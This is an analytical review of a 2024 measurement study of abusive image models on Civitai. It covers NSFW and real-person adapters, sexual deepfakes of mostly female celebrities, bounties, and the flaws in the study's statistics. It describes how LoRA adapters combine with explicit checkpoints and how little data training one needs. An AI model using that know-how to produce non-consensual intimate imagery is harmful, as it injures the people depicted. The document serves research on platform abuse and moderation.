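# The 2024 study of abusive image models on Civitai by Wei, Zhu, Hui and Tyson

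## Civitai and the data the study collected

In July 2024, Wei, Zhu, Hui and Tyson published *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, the first large measurement of Civitai, a website where people share AI models that generate images and the pictures they make with them. The study collected records of some 87,000 models and 2.7 million images. Civitai's own data marked 15.5% of the models as made to depict a real person and 8.7% as NSFW ("not safe for work", or sexual or otherwise adult). On average, the NSFW models received more downloads and tips than other models, while the real-person models received fewer.

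The word "abusive" in the title covers both groups, which is a broad use of the term because plenty of NSFW material depicts cartoon characters or invented people. The most serious concern is the overlap between the groups, non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's agreement.

### A hub for image models

Civitai opened in November 2022, the same year Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion. Earlier generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E ran on their developers' servers, where the developers could filter requests and results. But anyone could download Stable Diffusion's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model draws), run the model on their own computers without a filter, and train it further on pictures they chose.

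Civitai is a website where users upload AI models for others to download or run. It concentrates on image generation, whereas Hugging Face, the other large model-sharing hub, hosts models for all sorts of tasks. CTPwiki's *CivitAI*, an entry in a university wiki, compares the site to DeviantArt, where artists display their portfolios. The company raised $5.1 million in 2023 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*.

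Visitors can run a model on Civitai's own generator or download it to a private computer. Either way, they write a prompt, a description of the image they want. Many users then post their pictures to the site, often with the prompt and a list of the models used, so others can reuse them. Users or image-recognition software also add tags, short keywords that help people find content. As on other social networks, users can follow one another, mark favourites and leave comments.

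Users can also tip each other in Buzz, the site's own currency, which Civitai sells at 1,000 Buzz to the dollar. The sums are small. The sample record in *Models*, a page of Civitai's developer documentation, is for a popular anime model with about 1.27 million downloads and 156,742 Buzz in tips, or roughly $157. At that rate, tips seem to be more a sign of appreciation than a form of payment. Users can also earn Buzz through "bounties", which are paid requests for a particular model or image. Ghosh and her co-authors studied bounties, while Wei and colleagues looked only at tips.

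### Checkpoints and adapters

A checkpoint is a complete image model that can generate pictures by itself. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps, each guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Checkpoints are large files. The anime model in Civitai's documentation, for example, is about 6.8 gigabytes.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that lets a checkpoint generate one new person, style or subject. It can't generate images without a checkpoint. Most adapters on Civitai use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft for language models and described in *LoRA* (2021). Other developers later adapted it for image models.

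The method rests on a piece of matrix arithmetic. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, grids of numbers that transform the signal as it passes from layer to layer. Ordinary retraining may change every number in every grid. LoRA leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. Whoever trains the adapter keeps r, the rank, small. The file then needs r × (d + k) numbers for that matrix, instead of the d × k that a full correction would need.

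A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix holds 1,048,576 numbers. At rank 8, B and A each hold 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 numbers, so the adapter stores 16,384, about 1.6% of the original.

At rank 8, the correction can combine only eight independent patterns, while an unrestricted one could combine 1,024. Hu and colleagues expected that this limit would rarely matter, because the change a model needs for a new task would be much simpler than the model itself. Their experiments supported this for language models. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a rank of one or two could be enough even for matrices 12,288 numbers wide.

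Training also takes less memory. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Training then adjusts A and B while W stays frozen. Training software normally keeps extra working figures for every number it adjusts, so freezing W means it needs far fewer of them. For GPT-3, this cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and in one set-up the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Image models are much smaller than GPT-3, but the same method reduces the memory they need enough to train them on a home computer.

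When someone uses an adapter, the software adds its correction to the checkpoint, usually scaled by a strength the user picks. The sample image record on Civitai's *Images* documentation page lists one checkpoint and one LoRA at weight 0.65, which amounts to W + 0.65BA. Because the corrections are added, a user can combine several adapters or swap one for another. An adapter also works with any checkpoint of a compatible design.

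Adapters are unusually well suited to copying a single person. The checkpoint already supplies anatomy, skin, clothing, light and rooms, so the adapter only has to add what distinguishes one face and body from others. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that training one can take as few as 20 images, 24 gigabytes of video memory (a top-end gaming card) and about 15 minutes. Its figures come from model descriptions, Civitai's guidance and online tutorials. Some of the guidance concerned Flux, an image model released in August 2024, after Wei and colleagues had finished collecting data. Some of the most popular models used around 200 images, but many private people have more than 20 photographs on social media.

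Because adapters and checkpoints are separate files, a user can make pornographic images of a woman by combining an adapter trained on ordinary portraits of her with a checkpoint tuned for pornography. Nobody has to upload a single model that can both reproduce her likeness and generate pornography.

### The authors and their four questions

Yiluo Wei, Yiming Zhu, Pan Hui and Gareth Tyson carried out the study at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). They presented it at ACM Multimedia, a computer science conference held in Melbourne from 28 October to 1 November 2024.

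Journalists had already reported on sexual deepfakes made with models from Civitai. Academic work had mostly come at the subject from one side or the other: studies of model hubs dealt with GitHub and Hugging Face, often as a matter of software engineering, while studies of deepfakes dealt with pictures and videos already circulating on social media. On Civitai the tool, the picture and the person who shared them all appear in the same records. Wei and colleagues used this to ask four questions, which in plain words are these:

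1. What are the models and images about, and how common are NSFW content and real people among them?
2. How do users make the abusive images: with which models, with what prompts, and of whom?
3. Do abusive models and images get more downloads, favourites, comments and tips than the rest?
4. Where do the people who share them stand in the site's network of followers?

The third and fourth are related, because if abusive work brings its makers attention and standing, the social side of the site may be increasing the supply.

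### What they collected

The team collected its data through Civitai's public interface, which lets programs request the site's records directly, and with a web crawler, a program that visits pages and saves their contents. The data runs to 15 December 2023, about thirteen months after the site opened.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Models | 87,042 |
| of which checkpoints | 8.0% (about 7,000) |
| of which LoRA-type adapters | 84.4% (about 73,500) |
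| of which embeddings | 5.8% (about 5,000) |
| Images | 2,740,149 |
| Images with a prompt | 1,534,922 (56%) |
| Creators | 56,779 |
| Follower network | 214,218 users, 1,731,805 follow links |

Embeddings are even smaller than LoRA files. An embedding doesn't change the checkpoint's weights but, in effect, adds one new word to the vocabulary that prompts can use. Embeddings and LoRA-type files together make up about nine tenths of the collection, so most of what Civitai hosts needs a checkpoint to run.

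Each model's record lists its type, tags, downloads, comments and tips, and has two yes-or-no flags, one for NSFW content and one for real people. An image's record can list the models that produced it, so the team could measure a model's use by counting images. An image often lists several models, and it counts towards the use of each one. The sample image in Civitai's documentation, for example, lists five model versions.

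The prompt data need more caution than the other figures because 44% of the images in the study have no prompt. According to Civitai's current documentation, an image carries its prompt only if the uploader included it. People who remove their prompts may well write different ones from people who publish them, so any result about prompts on Civitai applies only to users who chose to publish theirs. For comparison, the team also took about 1.5 million prompts each from two existing collections: DiffusionDB, which covers the Stable Diffusion Discord server, and JourneyDB, which covers the commercial generator Midjourney.

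Civitai has grown since the study collected its data. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 231,252 models and 40.6 million images on 19 January 2025. That is 2.7 times as many models and nearly 15 times as many images as in the 2024 study, though the image ratio is probably less reliable because the two teams may have gathered images differently. Checkpoints had fallen to about 4% of models. Later in 2025, Civitai banned models of real people, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

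### What the records cannot show

Anyone who downloads a model can run it on a private computer, and the pictures they make there appear on Civitai only if they post them. Download counts don't show how many pictures people made with a model or what was in them. The study's image counts are therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how many more images people made.

The images most relevant to abuse are also the most likely to be missing from the data. Someone who has made a sexual picture of a classmate has strong reasons to keep it off a public gallery, and Civitai's rules forbade posting explicit images of real people in any case. Hawkins and colleagues, who worked with the same sort of records, concluded that data from the hubs cannot yield statistics on how much non-consensual intimate imagery people generate. They also could not count models that people share in private communities.

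People can also keep using a model after it is deleted from the hub. Wagner and Cetinic point out that copies stay on users' machines and can be shared through private channels. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the image board 4chan, found that many models deleted from hubs were still available for download elsewhere.

Wei and colleagues name two limitations of their study and do not mention private use. First, all their data come from one platform, and they hope to add two similar sites, PixAI and Tensor.art. The mix of content on those sites may differ, since Ghosh and colleagues describe them as places mainly for sharing and remixing pictures, without Civitai's formal market in paid requests. Second, they examined only NSFW content and deepfakes. They left for later work copyright infringement, offensive memes and false information, all of which people can produce with the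 same models.

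## How many models and images were explicit or showed real people

Wei and colleagues counted NSFW content and real people in two ways. They found NSFW content in 72% of Civitai's images with one method, and attributed fewer than 10% of images to NSFW models with the other. The two figures measure different things, and neither is the share of images that are pornographic.

### Counting by tags and counting by flags

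In the first method, the team took the 500 most common tags on models and the 500 most common on images, and used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to sort each list into themes. GPT-3.5 generated the themes from the tags alone. Two of the authors then moved misplaced tags and merged overlapping themes. A model or image fell under every theme that included at least one of its tags. Two of the themes were "NSFW content" and "Deepfakes", the study's word for realistic synthetic depictions of real people.

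For the second method, the team used Civitai's own NSFW and real-person flags, and counted the images that came from flagged models.

| | By tags | By Civitai's flags |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW models | 16.97% (14,773) | 8.75% (7,614) |
| Real-person or "deepfake" models | 23.54% (20,490) | 15.53% (13,516) |
| NSFW images | 72.05% | 9.54% (261,432) came from an NSFW model |
| Real-person or "deepfake" images | 32.98% | 5.46% (149,227) came from a real-person model |

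For images, the tags describe what the picture shows, while the flags describe the model that made it. These can easily differ, since people made most of the explicit images with models that had no NSFW flag. For models, both columns describe the model itself, and they differ mainly because the tags cover a broader range of content.

Some of the study's "Deepfakes" tags for images are very loose, such as "bands" and "realistic", neither of which identifies anyone. "Realistic" describes a photographic look, which a picture of an invented woman or an empty street can also have, so the 32.98% is not the share of images that show real people.

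The NSFW theme has a similar problem, because its image tags include "sexy attire", which Civitai rates PG-13, the second-lowest of five levels from PG to XXX. Ghosh and colleagues, who used the same ratings to study paid requests, counted only R and above as NSFW. Even that cutoff was strict by the standard of OpenAI's moderation software, which agreed better with Civitai's labels when the researchers treated R as safe too.

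Some models that should be flagged may not be. Civitai shows a notice on some paid requests for a real person's likeness, but among the 323 requests of this kind that Ghosh and colleagues found, it was missing from 14% of the non-explicit ones and 10 of the 24 explicit ones. Nobody has run the same check on the model flags, but if they have similar gaps, the 15.53% figure is too low.

A hand count gives some support for the flag on real people. Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 10,191 Civitai adapters and judged that 1,884 (18.5%) depicted an identifiable person. Their non-random sample covered adapters with at least 250 downloads whose names included Stable Diffusion or Flux, and the share was much higher for Flux (35%) than for Stable Diffusion (11%). Still, the result is closer to the 15.5% from the flag than to the 23.5% from the tags.

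For explicit images, Civitai's ratings are a better guide than either of the study's figures. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) covers 6.5 million images posted between October 2023 and April 2024. In the last three months of 2023, between 55% and 58% of new images had a rating above PG-13. That is at least 14 percentage points below the study's tag figure, even though Wei and colleagues' data also cover earlier months, when the NSFW share was lower. The ratings don't measure only sexual content, since R also covers graphic violence.

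So the flags are the better source for claims about how many NSFW and real-person models Civitai hosted. The 72% figure supports only claims about sexual or suggestive images in a broad sense. The study has no good figure for the share of images that show real people, because the 5.46% covers only images made with real-person models, and a checkpoint can sometimes produce a very famous face from a name in the prompt alone.

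### Whether NSFW content counts as abuse

Wei and colleagues accept that deepfakes are not inherently abusive, yet they treat NSFW content as an abusive theme without the same reservation. This is hard to defend, because a model of a real person raises the question of consent even if every picture is innocent, while an explicit drawing of an invented adult depicts nobody whose consent is needed.

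One argument for the broader view, made by Wagner and Cetinic, is that a constant supply of sexualised images of women does harm even when no particular woman is the target, because it normalises objectification and may drive women away from the site. Some NSFW material is also abusive regardless of who it shows. Wagner and Cetinic extracted the training captions from the 40,000 most downloaded models where they could. About 5.6% of the models with readable captions had keywords that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors, and 2.1% had the word "rape".

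These are good reasons to count such material separately, but they don't make the whole NSFW category abusive. Model-sharing hubs draw a similar distinction in their rules. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) compared the policies of seven hubs and found that all seven prohibited or restricted real-person likenesses, while only three prohibited or restricted sexualised poses.

Wang and colleagues used those rules as their definition of harm and searched eight hubs for models that broke them, up to May 2026. They found 23,947 models. About 76% were sexual, and only 935 depicted real people. That low count doesn't show that real-person models are rare, because the team searched for 99 keywords such as "NSFW" and "nudify", which could easily miss an adapter labelled only with someone's name. Civitai had also banned real-person models by then.

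### How often the two go together

To measure the overlap between real people and NSFW content, the most serious concern, Wei and colleagues compared the tags on models:

| | NSFW tag | No NSFW tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deepfakes" tag | 5,868 | 14,622 | 20,490 |
| No "Deepfakes" tag | 8,905 | 57,647 | 66,552 |
| Total | 14,773 | 72,269 | 87,042 |

To summarise the relationship they used the phi coefficient, a measure of correlation between two yes-or-no properties. Phi is 0 if the properties are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. To calculate it, multiply the two cells where the properties agree (both or neither), subtract the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

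φ = (5,868 × 57,647 − 14,622 × 8,905) / √(20,490 × 66,552 × 14,773 × 72,269)

The numerator is about 208 million and the denominator about 1,207 million, so phi is 0.17, as the study reports. Phi couldn't have reached 1 because the two groups differ in size. If every NSFW-tagged model had also had a "Deepfakes" tag, phi would have been 0.81.

Of the models with a "Deepfakes" tag, 28.6% also had an NSFW tag, compared with 13.4% of other models. Both tags appeared on 5,868 models, while about 3,480 would be expected if the tags were unrelated.

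NSFW tags were about twice as common on models with a "Deepfakes" tag, but 71% of those models had no NSFW tag. This supports a weaker claim than Wei and colleagues' conclusion that deepfakes on Civitai are likely to be abusive. Some of the link may not involve real people. If the model tags are as loose as the image tags, a photorealistic model of an invented woman could count as both NSFW and a deepfake.

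The team also looked for 14 tags that suggest fame, such as "actress", "singer" and "streamer". Of the 5,868 models in both themes, 3,271 (56%) had at least one of these tags. This group makes up 3.8% of all models on the site and is a firmer estimate of the overlap, though one of the tags, "artist", could refer to a painting style. The other 2,597 models could depict private people, famous people without those tags, or no real person.

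An unfinished first version of the paper, *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* (2024), has a result that points the other way. It found that flagged real-person and NSFW models were slightly less likely to be used together in the same image than chance would predict (phi −0.10). This figure can't cover all 2.7 million images, because flagged models were used in only 5.46% and 9.54% of them, so phi could go no lower than −0.08 even if no image combined the two kinds. The team probably used a smaller set, perhaps only images that listed their models.

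The two results are compatible because tags show how uploaders describe a model, while the draft's figure shows how people used models in the pictures they posted. People had good reason not to post explicit images of real people, so the negative figure is weak evidence about what they made in private.

### Who the models depicted

To find out who the real-person models depicted, the team had GPT-3.5 read the models' descriptions and list any real people along with their occupations. It found 8,297 different names in 10,170 models, about three quarters of those with the real-person flag. The ten occupations with the most images were:

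| Occupation | Models | Images | Images Civitai labelled NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actress | 3,916 | 50,843 | 9.73% |
| Model | 1,663 | 19,323 | 13.31% |
| Actor | 717 | 7,877 | 3.44% |
| Singer | 757 | 7,296 | 10.36% |
| Internet influencer | 296 | 3,323 | 13.12% |
| Character | 225 | 2,698 | 10.08% |
| Porn performer | 210 | 2,376 | 18.56% |
| Adult model | 275 | 2,239 | 8.35% |
| Streamer | 145 | 1,745 | 15.70% |
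| Idol | 166 | 1,239 | 7.75% |

The draft called social media celebrities the most common victims, and the published paper says "it is far more common to target online celebrities". The published claim is partly a comparison with politicians, and it is correct for them, since they appear in only 841 images. But entertainers appear in more images than online celebrities do. Influencers and streamers together account for 5,068 images, while actresses alone account for ten times as many.

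"Model" is an ambiguous occupation because it could include people known mainly from Instagram. But even if everyone in that category counted as a social media celebrity, social media celebrities would account for 24,391 images, less than half the total for actresses.

Civitai labelled 14.01% of the images of influencers and streamers as NSFW, compared with 13.61% for adult performers and 10.01% for the four entertainment occupations (actress, model, actor and singer). Most of the explicit images still showed entertainers, with roughly 8,550 compared with 710 of influencers and streamers.

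The 225 models in the "Character" row suggest a problem with the names. The team had asked GPT-3.5 for real people, but it described the subjects of these models as characters, many of them from films and video games. Some of these models could still reproduce an actor's face, because uploaders sometimes name a model after the actor's role. Hawkins and colleagues counted such models as depicting the actor.

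Wei and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's output for 100 random models and found the occupations correct for every name it gave. A sample of that size would include only about two "Character" models on average, so it could easily miss this kind of mistake. A perfect score on 100 cases is also consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. Errors at that rate wouldn't change the gap between actresses and streamers, but they could matter for the smaller rows.

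Later studies support the ranking. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the people behind Civitai's real-person adapters, and kept a result only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. Among the 8,243 people who remained, actors were the largest group for both women and men. The second largest group was adult performers for women and public figures for men. Hawkins and colleagues looked up the subjects of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models and found 46 from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities. Actors were also the largest group in the paid requests that Ghosh and colleagues studied.

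Real-person models show a much clearer pattern by gender than by occupation. There is only a hint of this in Wei and colleagues' table, which lists more than five times as many models of actresses as of actors. Hawkins and colleagues labelled gender by hand for 2,083 real-person models on Civitai and Hugging Face, and 96% depicted women. Of the 323 requests for real people in Ghosh and colleagues' data, 289 were for women and 31 for men. The share is even higher where the purpose is openly sexual. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found 864 adapters on 4chan that copied a specific person and that their publishers described as NSFW, and 98.6% targeted female celebrities.

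None of these methods reveals much about private people. A language model can't give the occupation of someone with no public record, and a web search may not find it either. Even the tag "Celebrity" doesn't prove that someone is famous, since Hawkins and colleagues found it on a model of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

### How the numbers changed after 2023

By January 2025, Wagner and Cetinic counted 33,804 adapters with the real-person flag, two and a half times the 13,516 models that Wei and colleagues had found about a year earlier. The share was almost the same, at 15.27% of adapters compared with 15.53% of all models in the earlier study. The number of real-person models rose because Civitai as a whole grew at about the same pace.

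Hawkins and colleagues found a similar total using a different method. They searched for the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders add themselves, and found 34,439 models with a total of 14.9 million downloads. Of these models, 14.5% also had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% had "nude" and 0.1% had "nsfw". Uploaders who advertised explicit images of a real person risked removal under Civitai's rules, which may explain the low numbers for the explicit tags better than a lack of demand for such images.

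Wagner and Cetinic found that NSFW images rose from 41% of new images on Civitai in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. These figures depend on how NSFW is defined. When they compared images of women and men, Wagner and Cetinic counted everything above PG as NSFW. If they did the same here, the 80% includes pictures of people in revealing clothes. The ratings also come partly from automated classifiers, and research has found that these mislabel pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. Women outnumbered men by about six to one in a sample of the images, so these errors could inflate the NSFW share.

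The rise itself is harder to dismiss, because De Rosa Palmini and colleagues also found one when they counted only images above PG-13. The share of such images rose from 55% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024. Monthly uploads more than quadrupled over the same period, so the number of new images above PG-13 grew from about 224,000 a month to 1.35 million.

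## How much the models were used and rewarded, and who made them

NSFW models on Civitai received more images, downloads and tips than other models, while real-person models received fewer of all three. Wei and colleagues identified both groups by Civitai's own flags and compared each with all the models that lacked that flag.

### Images per model

The team counted how many posted images listed each model. *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images*, the early draft of the paper, has the most detail:

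| Posted images per model | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW models | 22 | 36.36 | 100 |
| Models without the NSFW flag | 14 | 24.20 | 133 |
| Real-person models | 7 | 11.08 | 133 |
| Models without the real-person flag | 16 | 27.88 | 100 |

In the published text, Wei and colleagues mistakenly give the median of 16 and the mean of 27.88 for real-person models. The mean for those models is about 11 images, since they counted 149,227 images from 13,516 real-person models.

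Some models on Civitai have hundreds of thousands of downloads, yet no NSFW model in the data has more than 100 images. Such a round number suggests that the team's software stopped at about 100 images for nearly every model, though this is only an inference. Civitai's current documentation gives a limit of 200 images per request, but the limit may have been different in 2023. If there was a ceiling, the means understate how much people used the most popular models. The medians would be unaffected because they are far below 100.

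The counts also include the preview pictures that uploaders post to advertise a model. Half of the real-person models had seven images or fewer, so many of their counts may consist mostly of previews.

### Downloads, favourites and tips

| Mean per model | NSFW | No NSFW flag | Real-person | No real-person flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 3,843 | 1,156 | 582 | 1,539 |
| Favourites | 569 | 177 | 67 | 238 |
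| Tips (Buzz) | 70.3 | 36.5 | 6.6 | 45.2 |

NSFW models also received 1.96 times as many comments (4.53 against 2.31) and ratings 1.09 times as high (3.58 against 3.28 out of 5). Wei and colleagues' text swaps these two ratios, so users appear to have rated NSFW models almost twice as highly.

The comment figures for real-person models are probably wrong. The draft gives an average of 2.32 comments for real-person models and 3.24 for the rest, which implies an average of 3.10 for all models, but the NSFW figures imply 2.50. The draft also gives 2.32 and 3.24 when comparing models that do and don't require users to credit the uploader. There they do imply an average of 2.50, so someone probably copied them into the wrong column. The ratings for real-person models have the same problem, while the downloads and favourites pass this check.

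Multiplying the averages by the number of models gives about 121 million downloads in total. NSFW models were 8.75% of the models but had 24% of the downloads, or about 29 million. Real-person models were 15.5% of the models and had 6.5% of the downloads, or about 7.9 million.

The low average for real-person models is likely due to their narrower appeal. A model of one singer appeals only to people who want pictures of her, while a general pornographic model can appeal to anyone who wants explicit pictures. Even so, a model of a private person with only three downloads can do serious damage if one of the people who downloaded it is a classmate.

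Downloads of real-person models are also spread across many models. The 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models in Hawkins and colleagues' data had 1.43 million downloads between them, less than a tenth of the total for all 34,439. None of the 30 most downloaded adapters that Wagner and Cetinic listed in January 2025 was named after a real person, but the sixth, with 363,060 downloads, had a name that refers to "nudifying" people. People can combine an adapter like that with any compatible model of a real person, so downloads of real-person models don't reflect all of the demand for sexual images of real people.

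Real-person models had about 53 downloads for each posted image, compared with 55 for other models. The ratio should be higher for real-person models if people hid more of what they made with them, so there is no sign that they did. This evidence is weak because a ceiling of 100 images would have removed images mainly from the more popular models, and the image counts include the uploaders' preview pictures.

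The differences were smaller for individual images. NSFW images averaged 1,030 views, compared with 867 for other images. They also received more favourites and tips, but slightly fewer comments. Images made with real-person models averaged 747 views, compared with 959 for the rest.

These averages also give an estimate of the share of images that Civitai itself labelled NSFW. The real-person figures imply an average of 947 views across all images. The NSFW figures give the same average only if about 49% of images had the NSFW label, and the same calculation with favourites and tips also gives 49%. This is far below the 72% from the tags and closer to De Rosa Palmini and colleagues' 55% to 58% for late 2023.

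### What the statistics can show

Wei and colleagues tested the differences with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the models by, say, downloads, and checks whether one group tends to rank higher than the other. All the differences by flag were significant at p < 0.001, meaning that gaps this large would appear less than once in a thousand times if the groups came from the same distribution.

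In a dataset of 87,042 models and 2.7 million images, such a test can find even trivial differences significant. The draft used a related rank test on models with different licences and found a significant difference between averages of 2.43 and 2.44 comments. By contrast, models that required credit averaged 24% more downloads than those that didn't, but the Mann-Whitney test found no significant difference (p = 0.33), probably because a few very popular models raised the average.

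A few very popular models can greatly raise an average of this kind. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 collection of harmful models, the average was 8,801 downloads, but one model had 19 million, about 9% of the total.

The tests also don't show why the groups differ. The comparison doesn't adjust for age, and older models have had more time to collect downloads. It also mixes checkpoints with adapters. Checkpoints have a built-in advantage because every image needs one, while most real-person models are adapters.

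The totals in Hawkins and colleagues' study allow a fairer comparison, because they cover only adapters, all with at least 250 downloads:

| Mean downloads per adapter | Real-person | All others | Sexual by name | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 950 | 1,300 | 1,311 | 1,259 |
| Flux | 665 | 1,367 | 2,586 | 1,036 |

Real-person adapters still had fewer downloads than others, by 27% for Stable Diffusion and 51% for Flux, compared with 62% in the 2024 study. Part of the original gap therefore probably came from the type of model, although the 250-download cutoff also narrows the gap by removing the least popular adapters. The Flux adapters were at most about five months old, so age is unlikely to explain much of the Flux gap. Sexual adapters had 2.5 times as many downloads as others for Flux but only 4% more for Stable Diffusion.

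The draft also looked at whether flagged models with more posted images received more engagement, using Pearson's r, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a perfectly straight line. For real-person models, r ranged from 0.03 for tips to 0.34 for downloads. For NSFW models, it ranged from 0.11 for tips to 0.41 for ratings. Even the strongest of these linear relationships accounts for only about 17% of the variation (0.41 squared).

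The correlations can't establish that engagement promotes the making of abusive images, although the draft took them as evidence of this. People usually have to download a model, or run it on the site, before they can post images made with it, so downloads and images would rise together anyway. A model's age and prominence on the site could also increase both.

### The makers' place in the network

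Most creators in the study posted only images. A much smaller group of 7,399 people posted both images and models and made 89% of all the models, more than ten each.

To see whether people who shared abusive work were more prominent, the team used the site's follower network, which had about eight follow links per user. They calculated three measures:

- In-degree is the number of followers someone has.
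- Betweenness is how often someone lies on the shortest chain of follow links between two other users.
- PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, gives people a higher score if their followers also have high scores.

The team then compared creators who had shared at least three NSFW or real-person models or images with those who hadn't:

| Median, compared with other creators | People who shared models | People who shared images |
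|---|---|---|
| In-degree | 1.50 times | 6.00 times |
| Betweenness | 2.59 times | 0.00000135 against 0 |
| PageRank | 1.003 times | 1.005 times |

Wei and colleagues concluded that creators of abusive work have more followers, connect different parts of the network and attract more influential users. The PageRank figures barely support the last claim, since the differences are only 0.3% and 0.5%. PageRank gives everyone a minimum score, and most people with few followers probably score close to it.

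The other ratios can make small differences sound large. Six times as many followers could mean six followers instead of one. A betweenness of 0.00000135, on the usual scale, means being on about one in 740,000 of the shortest chains. Anyone who follows nobody scores zero, however many followers they have, so betweenness partly measures whether someone follows others.

The results are weaker still for people who share models. The team compared groups of creators in pairs, with six pairs for each measure. Among model creators, four of the six differences were significant for betweenness, but only two for in-degree and two for PageRank. Among image creators, five of the six were significant on each measure.

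The bigger problem is that the team counted anyone with at least three NSFW uploads as an NSFW creator, whether they had posted three images or three thousand. The rule covered 73% of active creators, so the label doesn't identify a distinctive minority.

People who post a lot are also more likely to count as NSFW creators. Suppose every upload had a 50% chance of being NSFW, whoever posted it. Someone with three uploads would have a 12.5% chance of counting as an NSFW creator, and someone with ten would have a 95% chance. People who post more probably also gain more followers, so NSFW creators would have more followers even if nobody cared whether the work was explicit.

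A better test would compare people with similar numbers of uploads, or use the share of each person's work that is NSFW. Without such a test, the network results don't show that abusive work makes people prominent. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless summarise the study as finding that creators of such work "often gain increased prominence". A single snapshot of the network can't show a gain, because some of these people may have had their followers before they posted anything explicit.

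### Who supplies models of real people

Later studies have better evidence on how few people make most of the real-person models. In Hawkins and colleagues' data, 2,804 people uploaded all the "Celebrity" models. One of them uploaded 975. Almost half (1,397) uploaded just one each, so the rest uploaded about 96% of the models.

Harmful models in general seem to come from a wider group of developers. Wang and colleagues found that 7,372 developers made the models in their collection, about three each on average, though 14 developers made more than 100 each. These model counts include different versions and copies of the same model, so the number of distinct models per developer is lower.

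Tips are unlikely to be the main motive for uploading these models. At Civitai's rate, all the tips on real-person models in the 2024 study came to about $90. Hawkins and colleagues put the total for "Celebrity" models at roughly $1,500 by the end of 2024, or about 50 cents per uploader.

Status may matter more. Wagner and Cetinic argue that Civitai encouraged people to make these models through a "celebrity-creator leaderboard", which could reward the most active uploaders even if each model had a small audience. Creators can also get approval elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that make sexual images of people without their consent, found that 89.7% of reactions to a shared LoRA were positive. On 4chan, mentions of tools and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, soon after Civitai removed its real-person models in May. Some of the supply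 may have moved there, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### Paid requests

Bounties are better evidence of what people will pay for, because the requester has to describe the work and offer a reward. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% were for LoRAs, which the requester and others could reuse, and 30% were for images.

About 48% of the requests were NSFW, and by September 2024 NSFW requests made up more than half of each week's total. They paid an average of $6.00, compared with $5.30 for other requests, but payments varied so much that this difference means little. Ghosh and colleagues treat the amounts as minimums because some requesters offered to pay people outside the bounty system.

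Only 6.7% of the requests were for real people, and most of those did not ask for explicit content. Of the 24 that did, 23 targeted women. The true number of explicit requests for real people may be higher, because the researchers searched only the titles and descriptions of the NSFW requests and would have missed any that identified someone only through a photograph.

In a notice on bounties for real people, Civitai told users that only work-safe images and non-commercial use were allowed, and offered the person depicted a way to have the bounty removed. Explicit bounties, where the notice mattered most, were the most likely to lack it. Civitai banned all bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some afterwards.

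In four cases, requesters said that the person was themselves or their spouse. One of them said that the example pictures showed his wife, but only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. The site gave her no way to confirm that she had agreed.

Requests for real people were slightly more concentrated than others. The most active 20% of requesters posted 56% of them, compared with 49% of the NSFW requests. Demand still came from many people, and the gap is small for a group of only 323 requests.

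Bounties are also only part of the paid market. Wang and colleagues traced 668 models on three hubs to one commission business, which listed prices for 649 characters and art styles and recorded 914 completed orders. The business dealt mainly in pornography and copyrighted characters. It took orders through an online form outside the hubs, so its income would not appear in Civitai's tips or bounties.

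## What the results mean for moderating model-sharing hubs

Wei and colleagues report that 88.40% of the NSFW images on Civitai came from models with no NSFW flag, so deleting every flagged model would affect at most 11.6% of these images. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people could make similar images with other models.

The flag is also a poor predictor of how people use a model. Flagged models produced 11.6% of NSFW images, only slightly more than their 9.54% share of all images.

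### Explicit prompts and ordinary models

Wei and colleagues suspected that people were getting explicit images from ordinary models simply by asking for them. To check, they ran the prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text from 0 to 1 and flags it as NSFW above 0.53. The tool flagged 404,330 prompts. The paper gives this as 27.24% of the total, but it is 26.3% of the 1,534,922 prompts collected. The difference may be because the tool failed to score some of them.

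Among the NSFW images from unflagged models, 41.91% had a flagged prompt. Multiplying the two shares (0.8840 × 0.4191) gives the paper's headline figure of 37.05%:

| How people made the NSFW images | Share |
|---|---|
| With an NSFW-flagged model | 11.60% |
| With unflagged models and a flagged prompt | 37.05% |
| With unflagged models and no flagged prompt | 51.35% |

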